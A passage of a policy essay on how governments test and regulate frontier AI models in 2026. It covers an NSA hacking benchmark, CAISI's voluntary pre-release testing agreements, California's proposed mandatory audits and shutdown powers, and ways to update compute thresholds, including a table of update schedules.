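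The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get early access to the most capable models. The paper proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish these criteria and that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

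That looks like a good compromise. A hacking test needs some secrecy, so that attackers can't learn what the government is unable to detect. But a secret test can stop working without the public finding out. When GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's Zero Energy network, the public learned that Britain needed a harder test. If a model beat the NSA's benchmark, outsiders wouldn't know, so somebody independent should be able to notice.

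The order is also narrow, covering hacking but not biological weapons or the use of AI to speed up AI research. Theo Bearman, one of the institute's researchers, wants both included. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies never plan to release. The early-access period is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Such models can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

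The access period of up to 30 days also limits which evaluations are possible. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. Thirty days is enough for METR's usual evaluation, but not for a trial with human participants or for building a replacement for a benchmark that turns out to be too easy. There is also no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework.

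The order does least about companies that follow the leading developers. The government finished its framework at the start of August, about four months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. In August, Z.ai also released GLM-5.3, which was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. The NSA can label such a model, but the label has no practical effect on a foreign company that has already published the weights.

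### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

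These agreements give the testers unusually good access. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model can do. CAISI can test in classified settings, bring in specialists from other agencies, and test again after release. UK AISI also relies on cooperation from developers, and has no power to delay a release whatever it finds.

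Agreements contain no threshold that could go out of date, and testers can move on to a new danger as soon as they know how to measure it. But the agreements are vulnerable to politics. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one haven't passed. One director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer.

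CAISI's capacity may also fall behind. It has done 40 evaluations in about two and a half years, or about 16 a year, although the recent pace is probably faster. Epoch AI's median projection implies about 70 new models a year above 10²⁶ FLOP between 2027 and 2030. CAISI wouldn't need to test all of them thoroughly, but it would need a way to decide which to leave out. The agreements also don't include Meta or any Chinese developer.

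California may make voluntary AI testing mandatory. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended independent testing against state standards throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies. Assigning auditors would ease the pressure on them to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

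The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Both measures depend little on predicting which models will be dangerous, so they should stay useful longer than a compute threshold. But a shutdown order would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

### Faster ways to revise a rule

One proposal is to define the threshold relative to the frontier. Epoch AI does this in its database, where it calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. A regulator could also cover every model that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI projects a median of 11 such models a year in 2030, with a range from 3 to 56, so the workload would stay manageable.

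But developers would have to know how much compute their rivals used, and most developers keep that secret. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favor definitions that developers can apply to themselves before training starts and that outsiders can check. A regulator could get around the secrecy by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing a new threshold on a fixed date.

Scheduled reviews are simpler, but their value depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose officials review a threshold every *r* years and each change takes *d* years to come into force. Just before a new threshold applies, the old one rests on evidence from r + d years ago, and frontier compute has since grown by a factor of

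5^(r + d)

The table compares some possible arrangements. The times for regulations are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Between reviews | Until a change applies | Growth in frontier compute before the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review, then a new statute | 12 months | 12 months | 25x |
| Yearly review, then a regulation | 12 months | 6 months | 11x |
| Review every six months, then a regulation | 6 months | 3 months | 3.3x |
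| Formula recalculated every year | 12 months | None | 5x |

California has the slowest of these. Lawmakers there could improve it a great deal by reviving the delegated power in SB 1047, even if reviews stayed yearly.

But the EU's experience suggests that giving officials the power to change a threshold doesn't mean they will use it. A better default would be a threshold that follows a formula automatically unless the regulator gives public reasons for stopping it. Officials would then have to justify keeping the threshold the same as well as changing it.

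A relative threshold would still miss every follower, and would miss more of them each year, so it needs a second rule based on capabilities. Regulators would use the relative threshold to decide which developers must look for new dangers. Once one of those developers found a dangerous capability, the developer of any later model with that capability would have certain duties, however little compute the model took to train. The regulator would have to test promising models from smaller developers to find those with the capability, and a small laboratory might not know that its model had it. Even so, this is more realistic than setting one compute figure that suits both leaders and followers.

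### A record that would show a regulator keeping pace

Regulators could add to evaluators' record of each dangerous capability the date they learned of it and the date a binding duty took effect. A regulator is keeping pace if the duty takes effect before an open-weight model with the same capability is released. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind the leading models, so there is very little time to write a new law after the first warning, and regulators need to have the necessary powers already.

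When GLM-5.3 came out, the United States had only a voluntary framework for AI models that can hack at the level of Mythos Preview. The EU had binding rules, but its AI Office had been able to enforce them for only a few weeks.

Regulators should also publish how many new frontier models they examined before release and how often their findings delayed or changed one. Counting information requests isn't enough, because a company can answer every request and release the model anyway. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, but a similar decision forced by a regulator would be much better evidence that the law works.

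The EU will soon test whether a regulator can deal with capable models trained with little compute. *Article 52*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Sooner or later, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP will match the hacking or biology abilities of one already on the list. The Commission can add that model without waiting for a new threshold, and the test will be whether it takes weeks or years to do so.
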